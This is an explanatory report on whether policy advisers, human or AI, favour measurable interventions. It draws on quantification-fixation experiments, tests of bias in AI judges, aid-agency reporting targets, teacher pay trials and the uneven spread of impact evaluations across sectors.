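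Applying priors consistently offers some protection against choosing them for convenience. Someone who uses a standard deviation of 8 to defend one reform has to use it for similar reforms they dislike, and has to accept that many of them would do harm. They also have to give more weight to bad results. If a study with a standard error of 6 puts a reform at −10, the wide prior gives an adjusted estimate of −5.7, whereas the narrow prior gives 0.8. An adviser can also state how wide its prior is and at what width its recommendation would change, so that the council can debate the width.

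### Paying to find out

Choosing the programme this year can be correct even if it is a mistake to leave the reform unmeasured. The value of information is how much we expect a decision to improve if we learn something before making it.

Suppose the council has $10 million, and the programme produces 5.8 units of benefit per $1,000. The reform has a one-in-ten chance of producing 15 and otherwise produces 2, so it averages 3.3. If the council has to choose now, it should fund the programme. But a pilot that revealed the reform's true value would let the council switch in the one case in ten where the reform is better. The average result would then be

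0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5.8 = 6.72

The council could spend up to about $1.37 million of its budget on such a pilot and still expect a better result than it would get without one. If the pilot recognised a good reform only half the time and never mistook a bad one for a good one, it would be worth up to about $730,000. If the reform could produce at most 5, the pilot would be worth nothing, because no result would change the decision.

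GiveWell uses this reasoning to choose research. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown considers a $2 million study with a 30% chance of moving $10 million a year to a better programme for ten years. The new programme would be 11 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and the old one is 10 times. Before any discount for delay, the expected gain is worth $30 million in cash transfers. On the same measure, the study costs $20 million, because the $2 million could have gone to the old programme.

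Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) report that GiveWell spends about $10 million a year on new randomised trials, and that some of the studies it funded affected tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in later grants. GiveWell (2026) reports that in 2025 it made 18 grants, worth about $39 million in total, specifically to improve future funding decisions.

Fat tails also affect what kind of study to run. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) finds that when tails are thin, the best strategy is to run a few large experiments, because a small one is unlikely to change anyone's mind. When tails are very fat, it is better to run many small experiments, because they can detect the largest effects, which account for most of the value. The effects in about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine had extremely fat tails, and the paper concludes that Bing should test more ideas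 with fewer users each.

Zoning reform takes years to show results, so a council can't directly copy Bing, which typically tests a change for a week. The council can instead bring in new rules one district at a time, or start recording rents and building permits before the law changes. An adviser that recommends the car park every year without suggesting either will have no better evidence about zoning in ten years than it has now.

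## Experiments on how people and AI judges weigh numbers

Better evidence can justify choosing the better-measured option, so a test for bias has to keep the evidence the same and change only how it is presented. Researchers have done this with people choosing a hotel, charity or park, and in most of the experiments people preferred whichever option did better on the attribute shown as a number. Similar tests of AI judges have mostly varied padding and citations rather than numbers.

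### The same facts as numbers or words

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants typically chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly assigned which attribute each participant saw as a number and showed the other in words, icons or a bar graph. They call the tendency to give more weight to the numerical attribute "quantification fixation".

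In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between Hotel Luxe, with five stars at $400 a night, and Hotel Milton, with three stars at $100. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. In the first group, 51.6% chose Luxe, compared with 33.0% in the second.

The table covers all eight experiments in the main paper. For each, it gives the share of people who chose the named option when its stronger attribute was given as a number, and the share when its weaker attribute was.

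| Option | Number for stronger attribute | Number for weaker attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating and higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site with better connections | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker with the better maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with the better finance score, in person | 56.7% | 41.4% |
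| The same charity, national sample | 56.0% | 25.9% |
| Park with the greater benefit, round numbers | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| The same park, awkward fractions | 72.7% | 78.4% |

In the promotion experiment, participants chose between an employee more likely to advance and one more likely to stay with the firm. About 28% chose the one more likely to advance when both likelihoods were numbers and 33% when both were words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share rose to 44% when only the likelihood of advancement was a number, and fell to 22% when only the likelihood of staying was. Participants had a key that translated the words into numbers ("Almost certain" meant 95%), so they did not have to guess what the words meant.

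The effect persisted when real money was at stake. In the hiring experiment, participants chose an online worker and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They could see the worker's scores in a maths game and in a game about judging angles. The maths score predicted trivia performance better, and participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less than those who saw the maths score as a number. In the donation experiments, the researchers gave a real dollar to whichever of two environmental charities the participant picked. They also ran a version through social media adverts, with $1,000 for the winning charity, but recruited only 236 of the 1,000 people they needed. The gap was about 13 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample that small.

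The public works experiment is the closest to a council's decision. In it, 2,000 people imagined voting on part of their city's budget. They chose between two proposed parks, one scoring higher for community benefit and the other for efficiency. When the numerical scores were 75/100 and 25/100, the park with the greater benefit won 84.1% of votes if benefit was shown as a number and 75.0% if efficiency was. Other participants saw the same proportions written as 51/68 and 23/92. Among them, the preference for the attribute shown as a number disappeared and may have reversed slightly.

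### Why people favour numbers

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to numbers being easier to compare. It is easy to see that 75 is three times 25, but most people have to work out 51/68, and a bar that is three-quarters full is probably easier to read than that fraction. Awkward fractions also weakened the effect in a second experiment with different scores.

People who said they were comfortable with numbers showed the effect more strongly, but those who scored higher on a short maths test did not reliably show a stronger effect. Skill with numbers therefore seems to do little to prevent it.

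The researchers also tested several other explanations for the effect. People did not take a number as a sign that an attribute mattered more. In a choice of restaurants, about three-quarters rated cost as more important than travel time, whichever was given as a number. The effect persisted when the number was a range, such as $25 to $45, so false precision doesn't explain it. Participants remembered numerical attributes only slightly better, and making them wait ten seconds before choosing did not remove the effect. The experiments leave open whether people also trust numbers more. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect might vanish or reverse where putting a number on something feels distasteful, as it might in a moral decision.

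Whether a number helps an option depends on which feature it describes. *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* reports a version of the experiment in which each participant saw only one hotel. Of those shown Luxe, 72.4% would have booked it when its five-star rating was given as a number, compared with 40.2% when its $400 price was. In a council memo, a column of costs would similarly favour the cheaper scheme, which could be the structural one.

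The experiments show that format can change a choice between equally well-described options. This is a narrower finding than a preference for measurable policies, because in the paired choices both options had a number for the same attribute. The experiments did not test, for example, a memo that gives figures for a supervised car park but only a paragraph of argument for zoning reform.

### When accurate data narrow a search

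Data can also lead a group to a worse result even when everyone reads them correctly. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) name this after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see.

The researchers tested the idea in an online game with 180 participants, who played in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% likely), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). Players took turns picking a mountain, and could pick one that somebody else had already chosen. The game then revealed the gems in the chosen mountains, and everyone picked again. Players earned the full value of their gem both times, even if others had picked the same mountain. In some rounds, the game revealed one mountain's gem before anyone chose.

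In one set of values used in the experiment, a topaz is worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11, and an unexplored mountain is worth 4 on average. If the game reveals a ruby at the start, a player can take it twice and earn 12. A player who explores alone and then takes the best known gem earns only 11 on average, so each player would rather leave the exploring to others. But if the game reveals nothing and the group spreads out over all five mountains, each player can expect about 13, so revealing the ruby makes everyone worse off.

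The results over 720 rounds mostly matched this prediction:

| Revealed at the start | Effect compared with no data |
|---|---|
| Topaz | No significant difference |
| Ruby | Group earnings fell by about 5%, and the chance of finding a diamond fell by 56% |
| Diamond | Group earnings rose by 44.5 percentage points, as a share of the maximum possible |

Competition weakened the effect. When no more than three players could profit from the same mountain, revealing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, although players still explored less. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the initial data made no significant difference.

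Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in genetics. Diseases for which researchers had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than diseases whose early leads were all weak. For example, a 1982 study linked Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, to the wrong gene, and researchers did not find the right one until 1999. This evidence is harder to interpret than the game's results because the score that defines a breakthrough depends partly on how many sources support a gene, so it partly measures how much attention the gene has received.

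Cities could have the same problem. If good trials show that a programme works moderately well, each council may do best by copying it, even though all of them would gain if one tried a reform that might work much better. An AI adviser that recommends the best choice for each council separately would reproduce the problem. To avoid this, it would have to count what other councils could learn from a pilot. If big successes are too rare to be worth looking for, copying the known programme is best for the group too.

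### How AI judges react to length and citations

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a set of tests for bias in AI judges. In a typical test, the judge picks the better of two answers. A language model then alters one of them in a way that should not affect its quality, for example by padding it or adding an invented reference, and the judge chooses again.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts when a question is simply repeated, so the effect of adding an invented citation has to be measured against that baseline. ChatGPT changed about 34% of its verdicts when the citation was added and 9% when the question was repeated, so the citation accounts for roughly 24 percentage points. For GPT-4-Turbo, the difference is only 1 point. Padding accounted for between 2 and 11 points across the six judges.

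A changed verdict doesn't show whether the judge favours the addition. Ye and colleagues noticed that some judges preferred longer answers while others marked them down. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated the tests, adding citations and padding to each answer in turn. A judge that favours citations will be less accurate when one is added to the worse answer and more accurate when one is added to the better answer.

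| Share of verdicts for the better answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Median of five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 47% | 75% | 89% |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| No padding | 86% | 99% | 97% |
| Padding on the worse answer | 72% | 97% | 98% |
| Padding on the better answer | 95% | 95% | 85% |

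GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured both citations and padding. The judges from 2026 penalised both, and GPT-4o already penalised citations in 2024. The assumption that AI judges favour references and length therefore rests on a finding about older models.

It is less clear that the newer judges are wrong to object, because the citations were all invented and some were absurd. One was a quotation about young birds leaving the nest, attributed to Nelson Mandela. A careful human judge might also mark down an answer that contained it. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are biased against references in general.

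Other signs of authority had little effect on the 2026 judges. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer, or a label attributing that answer to a famous model, changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Typed decision models, a new kind of AI judge that returns probabilities instead of text, were affected more. The claim about what most people preferred changed 27 verdicts in 100 for one of these models.

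Emotional tone had a larger effect than any of these. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%, although the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. If the same happens with policy advice, these judges might undervalue a good case for reform because it sounds angry.

Studies of judges that mark one answer at a time also find little reward for length. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that padding lowered the average score GPT-4o gave only from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10, while a wrong or irrelevant reference lowered it to 3.94. The second figure is hard to interpret because the researchers meant to keep only altered answers that the same model scored at 9 or above. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*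 (2026) tested an automated system that marks written responses to scenarios. Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer but left their average score unchanged. Longer responses scored higher only if the extra text added something new.

### Do language models favour numbers?

None of these studies added figures to an answer to see whether the judge would prefer it. There also seems to be no published test of quantification fixation in language models, though the random swap that Chang and colleagues used would be easy to repeat on them.

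The results on citations and padding are weak evidence of how judges weigh numbers. A judge can mark down an answer for a fake reference and still favour one that includes a figure such as "houses 30 people". A figure can also be useful information, so a fair test would have to compare it with the same information in words.

The human explanation may not apply to models, because what is easy for a person to compare is not always easy for a model. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) finds that even GPT-4.1 makes many mistakes when asked whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580, although language models can easily compare 570 with 580. Models that work through a problem before answering, which GPT-4.1 does not, may make fewer of these mistakes. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that irrelevant numbers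 in a question can distort a model's output, especially if the model is small. Neither paper shows that models prefer options described with numbers.

### Readers and raters

Quantification fixation could affect advice at two points, when someone reads it and when developers train the adviser.

The case for an effect on readers is fairly direct. Suppose an adviser correctly reports that a car park would move 30 people into homes, and that conversion grants would move somewhat fewer but ease rents across the city. If the report gives a number for the people housed but only describes the effect on rents in words, the experiments suggest that some readers will give rents too little weight, even if the adviser has no bias. How many would do so is uncertain. Most participants were members of the public answering two- or three-minute surveys, whereas council officers may spend weeks on a decision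 and have to defend it to colleagues. The parks experiment, the nearest equivalent, found a gap of only 9 percentage points.

Developers often train an adviser's reward model on people's choices between answers. If those people favoured answers with figures, the adviser could pick up the same preference. This effect of training is an inference, and the experiments on people support only the premise that people favour answers with figures. Even that support is indirect, because the participants were choosing hotels and charities rather than grading advice.

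AI judges can also supply the signal used to train new models. Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models, though they cite earlier research that found a preference for longer answers. When they added citations or a claimed majority, the typical typed decision model often kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 10 percentage points. A developer who used that probability as a training score would pass the shift on to the new model.

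Gao and colleagues came closest to testing the training step. They trained one copy of a small language model on 50 answers altered to include features such as padding, and another on 50 clean answers. When GPT-4o judged the results, the copy trained on altered answers averaged 8.46, against 8.86 for the other. With a different judge, it scored slightly higher, at 8.57 against 8.51. These averages don't show whether the model had begun to pad its own answers or whether it would have given different policy advice.

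## What targets and reporting did to aid agencies and public services

Aid agencies and schools had to report numbers for decades before people began asking language models for advice. Staff sometimes raised the numbers in ways that undermined the goals behind them, but in other cases, paying people based on the numbers produced real gains.

### A complaint from the head of USAID

Andrew Natsios ran USAID, the American government's aid agency, in the early 2000s. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), he calls it a central principle of development theory that the most easily measured programmes are the least transformational. He divides USAID's work into delivering goods and services (bednets, vaccinations, food), building local institutions, and persuading governments to reform their policies. Staff can count what they deliver and largely control whether it arrives.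 Institutions and reforms take years and need the consent of people in power, and Natsios argues that they lost funding as a result.

He supports this with budget figures. Health programmes grew from about 6% of American foreign aid in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. In 2009, programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8%, or 4% without Afghanistan and Iraq. In the 1980s, USAID gave 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships to officials and others in poor countries, and its staff considered this their most successful kind of programme. By 2010 it gave fewer than 1,000 a year. Natsios blames the fall on demands for quick results, which scholarships can't produce.

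He attributes the shift to what he calls the counter-bureaucracy, meaning the auditors, budget offices and congressional committees that oversee the agency. Herbert Beckington, USAID's inspector general from 1977 to 1994, criticised projects in his audits for missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork. A 1993 law then required every federal agency to set goals and report its performance against them. USAID applied the law more strictly than it had to, and asked for indicators that would show change from year to year. Brian Atwood, who ran the agency at the time, recalls that inspectors wanted new goals every six months, although some programmes needed five to ten years. By the second year, he says, inspectors were using the system to shut down programmes that weren't working in the short term.

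Beckington never troubled the disaster relief bureau where Natsios then worked. Natsios later concluded that this had much to do with the bureau's quick, visible and measurable results. The auditors also used a figure to justify their own budgets, the money their audits had supposedly saved. USAID officers told Natsios that this encouraged the auditors to exaggerate waste.

Natsios's clearest example of a bad target comes from Afghanistan. The Pentagon wanted to judge the education programme by the number of schools built. The American military built schools quickly, but the education ministry often had no staff for them, and people used the buildings for other things. USAID wanted to count pupils, textbooks and trained teachers who turned up for work. Natsios concedes that even these figures would not have shown whether the children were learning.

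All this is testimony and argument from Natsios, who is defending the agency he used to run. The budget figures can't show that measurability caused the shift, and he gives other reasons for it. He says nobody lobbies against fighting disease, whereas governance programmes threaten powerful people in the countries that receive them. The extra health spending may also have been a good choice, since he credits an American programme with substantially reducing malaria where it worked.

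Some of his own examples also weaken the principle. USAID helped build a network of clinics in Afghanistan, and its health staff predicted that results would take six or seven years. By 2008, deaths among children under five had fallen by 26%. He also cites a study that used standard indices of democracy to assess 20 years of USAID's democracy programmes. It found a significant positive effect, some of which appeared years after the spending. Researchers could measure the results of both, but not within six months. His evidence supports a narrower claim, that short reporting deadlines count against programmes that take years to show results. The ban on leaded petrol, a structural policy with easily measured effects, is a counterexample to the broader principle.

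Readers of Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010), a blog post about the essay, raised two further objections. One pointed out that oversight grew tighter partly because aid agencies had a poor record of overseeing themselves. Another noted that the American malaria programme counted the nets it shipped and handed out instead of using a better measure, the data on parasites and anaemia that household surveys often already collected.

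### What tight control costs

The political scientist Dan Honig tested a related idea on thousands of projects. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018) argues that aid agencies with insecure political support control their field staff tightly because they need figures to show legislators. Tight control can prevent fraud and careless work, but it may also lead staff to pursue the target while neglecting its purpose. It may also prevent them from acting on "soft information", which a skilled observer can use but can't prove to anyone else, such as a sense that a minister is about to lose his job.

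*Navigation by Judgment*, an earlier paper (Honig, 2014), gives an example from Liberia. The title is Honig's term for relying on field staff to steer a project. After the civil war, the health minister wanted an office to manage the ministry's finances. USAID at first declined to help, but DFID, Britain's aid department at the time, agreed to. DFID's staff soon judged that the office had the wrong people and arranged to replace them, before they had any performance data to support the decision. The office later won praise for its professionalism.

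For the 2018 study, Honig collected 9,312 projects that nine agencies had carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Each had a success rating, which he converted where necessary to a scale from 1 to 6. He used an index of state fragility, from 0 to 25, to represent how unpredictable each country was. He also gave each agency an autonomy score between 0 and 1, based partly on how predictable its funding was and how far it let recipient governments manage the money.

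Projects did worse in more fragile states, but the decline was much smaller for agencies with more autonomy. In his main model, each extra point of fragility changes the expected rating by

−0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy

The table applies this to a move from a state like Armenia, with a fragility score of 7 in 2014, to one like Nigeria, with 17.

| Agency's autonomy | Expected fall in rating |
|---|---|
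| 0.56 (lowest in the data) | 0.55 |
| 0.66 (average project) | 0.35 |
| 0.80 (highest in the data) | 0.06 |

A fall of 0.55 is about half the standard deviation of all the ratings, so the difference is large enough to matter. The difference shrinks when Honig compares only projects in the same narrow sector, with falls of about 0.49 for the least autonomous agency and 0.22 for the most autonomous.

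Agencies grade their own projects or hire others to do so, and a project that one agency rates 4 might get a 3 from another. Honig therefore compares each agency only with itself, in more and less stable countries, so his method can't show that autonomous agencies do better overall. The result holds when he accounts for who graded the projects, and he found no sign that autonomous agencies were choosing easier places to work.

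The analysis covers only nine agencies, each with a single autonomy score, and the agencies may differ in other ways that affect how they cope with instability. The score also doesn't measure reporting requirements directly. USAID, the subject of Natsios's complaint, isn't in the analysis. Its autonomy score was 0.36, far below the range in the data, so the formula can't reliably predict how its projects would fare.

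### Counting trainees in South Africa

Honig's case studies compare USAID directly with DFID. In the mid-2000s, both agencies were trying to help South African municipalities manage their money and services. USAID began with training sessions, often lasting a day or less, and counted the sessions and the people who came. DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported against.

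USAID's figures for sessions held and people attending were accurate, but several of those who ran the project told Honig that the training achieved little. One manager said the team had chosen its indicators because they were easier to count. DFID's project was no great success, but Honig judges it substantially better, because advisers who lived in a town could often find some way to change how its offices worked. USAID later placed advisers in municipalities too, though still with targets for things like meetings held and guidelines drafted.

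The comparison rests largely on interviews, and the projects differed in more than their reporting. A resident adviser may simply be more useful than a one-day course. But according to Honig, USAID had considered resident advisers at the start and rejected them partly because their work would be hard to measure consistently. Measurability therefore affected which option the agency chose as well as how it managed it afterwards, which is close to the bias in question for AI advisers.

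Both projects were meant to improve administration, where counting activities is a poor way to measure success. In a 2014 paper, Honig examined whether the kind of task makes a difference. In sectors such as road and power line construction, where an inspector can check the result, he found no relationship between autonomy and how well projects coped with fragile states, and so no evidence that either autonomy or tight control was better. He did find a relationship in 1,530 projects in administration and policy management. Some of the narrower categories had only a few dozen projects, such as 39 in transport management and 55 in agricultural policy, so their individual results deserve little weight.

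### Civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, compared management practices across government organisations in Nigeria. They combined a survey of management in these organisations with independent engineers' assessments of how much of each of 4,700 public projects had been completed. Organisations that gave civil servants more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less. Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern in progress reports on 3,600 projects in Ghana.

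These results don't fit the idea that monitoring simply draws effort towards whatever is easy to count, because completion is easy to count and closer monitoring should then have raised it. Monitoring may instead have taken up staff time or stopped people from solving problems as they arose. Or managers may watch more closely when a project is already in trouble, which the two studies can't rule out because they report correlations.

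### Two trials of teachers' pay

Randomised trials can rule out reverse causation. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial of a programme in Kenya that gave primary school teachers prizes for their pupils' exam results. A 2012 review by the same researchers, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, explains that they randomly assigned 50 of 100 rural schools to the programme and used the other 50 as controls. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya*, the prizes were worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary and went to teachers in the schools with the highest or most improved scores. Pupils who missed the exam received a low score, so that teachers could not gain by keeping weak pupils away.

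Pupils in the programme did better on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other, unrelated exams. More of them sat the exams, as the penalty encouraged, but the dropout rate did not change. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The gains disappeared after the programme ended, according to NBER's *Teacher Incentives*, a summary of an earlier version of the study. These results fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teachers' pay.

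A larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a different result. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) compared 100 government primary schools that paid bonuses to individual teachers, 100 that paid them to all the teachers as a group, and 100 that paid none. The bonuses depended on how much pupils improved in maths and language. They averaged about 3% of a year's pay, or roughly a third of a month's salary, similar to the Kenyan prizes.

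| | Kenya | India, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded exams | Higher scores | Higher by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language |
| Unrewarded exams | No gain | Higher by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies |
| Teacher attendance | No change | No change |
| Exam preparation | More sessions | More extra classes and practice tests |

In a follow-up, Muralidharan studied pupils who had spent all five years of primary school with teachers on individual bonuses. The pupils scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies, although their teachers earned no bonus for either subject. The bonuses were still in place, so this doesn't show whether the gains would have lasted after the bonuses ended.

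Teachers in both countries responded in much the same way, with extra preparation and no improvement in attendance, so something else must explain the different results. The design of the exam may have contributed. The Indian exam included both textbook-style questions and unfamiliar questions on the same ideas, and pupils improved on both. A teacher who drilled only the textbook questions would have earned less. Effort on the rewarded subjects may also have helped with others, since a child who reads and calculates better can learn more science. The form of the reward may have mattered too, since an Indian teacher earned more for each extra point of improvement, while a Kenyan school had to beat other schools to win anything. The trials differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show which was decisive.

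### When targets distort

The cases suggest that a target does most harm when people can easily raise the number without improving the outcome. USAID's contractors in South Africa could always raise theirs by holding another session. The conceptual questions in India made such shortcuts harder, because preparing pupils for them meant teaching the subject.

A crude target can work if meeting it usually leads to the intended result. The International Growth Centre's *Choices, choices*, a critical review of Honig's book on the same subject, points out that paying teachers to turn up has improved learning, even though attendance is a very crude measure. Teachers who are in the classroom will usually teach. The review also retells one of Honig's cases from East Timor, where a project used an equally easy measure, the number of agricultural trainers it had trained. The figures stayed good, but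 farmers gained nothing because the trainers kept leaving for better jobs once they qualified.

A target can also be bad without anybody gaming it, either because it covers too short a period or because conditions change after it is set. A six-month target would have made the Afghan clinics look like a failure for six years. In Liberia, USAID set performance targets in advance for its health funding, but conditions were so unstable that it had to keep revising them, at some expense.

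Relying on judgement also has drawbacks, as Honig acknowledges. Field staff can be wrong, lazy, prejudiced or corrupt, and looser control makes these problems harder to detect. He calls judgement a second-best strategy, for use where targets would do more harm. The International Growth Centre's review argues that judgement works only with motivated staff, so agencies should first hire better. It also suggests paying for a final outcome and leaving the method open, as one scheme for girls' schooling does. This keeps the benefit of judgement but requires an outcome that can be measured before payment is due, so it would be hard to write such a contract for a new constitution.

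### What carries over to AI advisers

None of these studies involved AI, and the fear of blame they describe has no obvious counterpart in it. One USAID official told Honig that the restrictions from above "make you cautious". An AI adviser has no job to lose and no budget to defend before Congress. It can recommend resident advisers over training sessions without later having to explain to an auditor why there are no countable results. If fear of blame were the only cause of the pattern Natsios describes, AI advice might be a remedy.

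But an agency that builds or buys an AI adviser still has to report on its targets, and it can pass them on to the adviser. It might judge the adviser by whether the programmes it recommends meet their indicators within a year, or ask only for options that come with quarterly figures. Since 1969, USAID has required project documents to use a standard framework that lists activities, outputs, purposes and goals, which an AI adviser may find easier to fill in for training sessions than for a resident human adviser. The AI adviser could follow its instructions perfectly and still steer money towards what is easy to count. Changing the model would not help much if the agency kept the same requirements.

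The argument about soft information applies more directly to AI advisers. An adviser that works from documents, like a manager at headquarters, knows only what somebody wrote down. In South Africa, it would have concluded from the attendance figures that USAID's training was on course, while people running the sessions could see that it was failing. Even an adviser that gave no extra weight to numbers would have had no reason to recommend anything else.

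Language models can read long reports quickly, which gives them one advantage over that manager. Counts are appealing partly because a busy official can compare 50 projects by looking at one column. One person who worked on DFID's project described its reporting as richer in content and "not a numbers game", but such reports take much longer to read. If a language model can compare 50 of them reliably, an agency has less need to reduce each project to a number. Field staff would still have to be willing to report that a project was failing, and they may not be if the same report goes to the auditors.

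## Which interventions get studied and which do not

Researchers have evaluated some kinds of policy more than a thousand times and others hardly at all. An AI adviser that relies on published research could therefore favour well-studied policies, even if it interprets every study correctly.

### Counting the studies

In *The growth of impact evaluation for international development*, Cameron, Mishra and Brown (2016) searched for every published impact evaluation of a development programme and found 2,259 from 1981 to 2012. An impact evaluation estimates what a programme caused by comparing the results with what would have happened without it. Some evaluations use randomised trials, and others use quasi-experimental methods, which rely on a comparison that researchers did not create, such as one between districts that adopted a rule early and those that adopted it late.

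| Sector | Evaluations | Share using a randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Health, nutrition and population | 1,476 | 83% |
| Education | 521 | 58% |
| Social protection | 341 | 41% |
| Agriculture and rural development | 219 | 21% |
| Public sector management | 74 | 45% |
| Urban development | 19 | 16% |
| Economic policy | 16 | 0% |
| Energy | 14 | 0% |
| Transport | 9 | 22% |

Although some evaluations count towards more than one sector, there were about 90 evaluations of health programmes for each one of economic policy. Public sector management is an exception. Of its 74 evaluations, 33 used randomised trials, so researchers can evidently run trials on some of the work of government.

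In a sample of these studies, results also took longer to appear in social science journals than in health journals, with an average of 6.2 years between the last data collection and publication, compared with 3.8 years.

Having few studies matters more where a lot of money is spent. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) keeps the largest database of such studies and has compared its contents with aid spending. The last column covers systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question.

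| Sector | Share of aid, 2008–2017 | Share of evaluations | Share of systematic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and civil society | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Transport and storage | 10.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Energy | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Population and reproductive health | 9.9% | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| Health | 7.1% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Social protection | 3.5% | 15.0% | 5.1% |

Health had about 47 times as many evaluations per dollar of aid as transport. Reviews are even more concentrated in health, with 72% in the two health categories. A careful adviser might prefer reviews to single studies, and it would then have even less evidence on government reform.

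These shares show that evaluators have not divided their studies among sectors in proportion to spending. They don't show how much research each sector ought to get, because a road costs far more than a vaccination campaign and a government may already know roughly what the road will do. But it would be hard to argue that donors understand governance ten times better than health.

Sabet and Brown (2018) counted 4,205 evaluations up to September 2015, and 3ie's database now has more than 22,500, just over half of them quasi-experimental. Its contents have also changed. *Half-time for SDG evidence generation* (Engelbert, Ravat and colleagues, 2023) counted evaluations of all programmes except health programmes. Agricultural training had the most, with 643, followed by environmental regulation (609), conditional cash transfers (489) and unconditional cash transfers (340).

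Structural interventions can attract plenty of research, as environmental regulation has. Nearly all of the recent surge in such research comes from researchers in China, who use existing data to study their own government's policies. Engelbert and colleagues warn against assuming that the results apply elsewhere. They also found that institutions and justice still account for a much smaller share of evaluations than of aid.

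Counts can mislead when they depend on labels. The Center for Global Development's *International Climate Finance* found 31 evaluations that mention climate change mitigation in the same database, compared with 2,133 for nutrition. That is fewer than one per $1 billion of 2022 aid with mitigation as an objective, compared with 136 for nutrition. But many studies of pollution rules may never use the word "mitigation", and a search for "air pollution" found 247 evaluations. Fewer than a quarter of the mitigation studies measured greenhouse gas emissions, which is more informative than the number of studies.

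In *What does the development economics literature study the most?*, Leight used AI to classify 1,600 development papers published in leading economics journals between 2021 and 2025. Only 25% reported randomised trials. Firms were the most common topic, followed by labour, political economy, behavioural economics, and trade and macroeconomics, all ahead of health and education. Leight left out the specialist journals in trade and macroeconomics, so the true share of those topics is probably higher.

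An adviser's exposure to the skew therefore depends on its sources. An adviser that searches a database of trials will find little on economic policy, but a language model's training data will contain a great deal about it if that data includes economics journals, textbooks and newspapers.

### The inverse evidence law

Public health researchers noticed a similar gap two decades ago. Ogilvie, Egan and colleagues (2005), in *Systematic reviews of health effects of social interventions*, looked back at a review of ways to get people to walk or cycle instead of driving. If the review had included only randomised trials, it would have missed evidence about whole populations. The researchers warned that ranking studies rigidly by design could reinforce an "inverse evidence law", under which least is known about the interventions most likely to influence whole populations.

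Researchers can test travel advice by randomly assigning it to a few hundred commuters, but a parking charge or a zoning code covers a whole city at once. The parking charge could change far more journeys than the advice and still have weaker evidence behind it.

Ogilvie and colleagues also examined the studies that their review had excluded for weak design. These studies did not change the overall conclusions about what works, but they added options that the review would have missed, including parking charges and organised health walks. They also challenged some assumptions about what progressive transport policies achieve. Including weaker evidence therefore has a modest benefit for an adviser that has to list the options, although it did not strengthen the case for any of them.

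The law is a generalisation from one field and has clear exceptions. Economists have studied tobacco taxes intensively because the taxes differ between places and change on known dates, and because sales records already exist. Chinese environmental regulation offers researchers the same advantages.

### What a trial can establish

Development economists have argued for years about whether the popularity of randomised trials has distorted their subject. In *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (2018), Martin Ravallion, a former research director at the World Bank, argues that it has. Trials are hard to use for a port, a currency reform or a change in trade policy, so researchers who insist on them will learn about a biased selection of policies. Ravallion also disputes that a trial always gives the better answer. With a fixed budget, a large study without random assignment may come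 closer to the truth than a small trial, even if the larger study's method is slightly biased.

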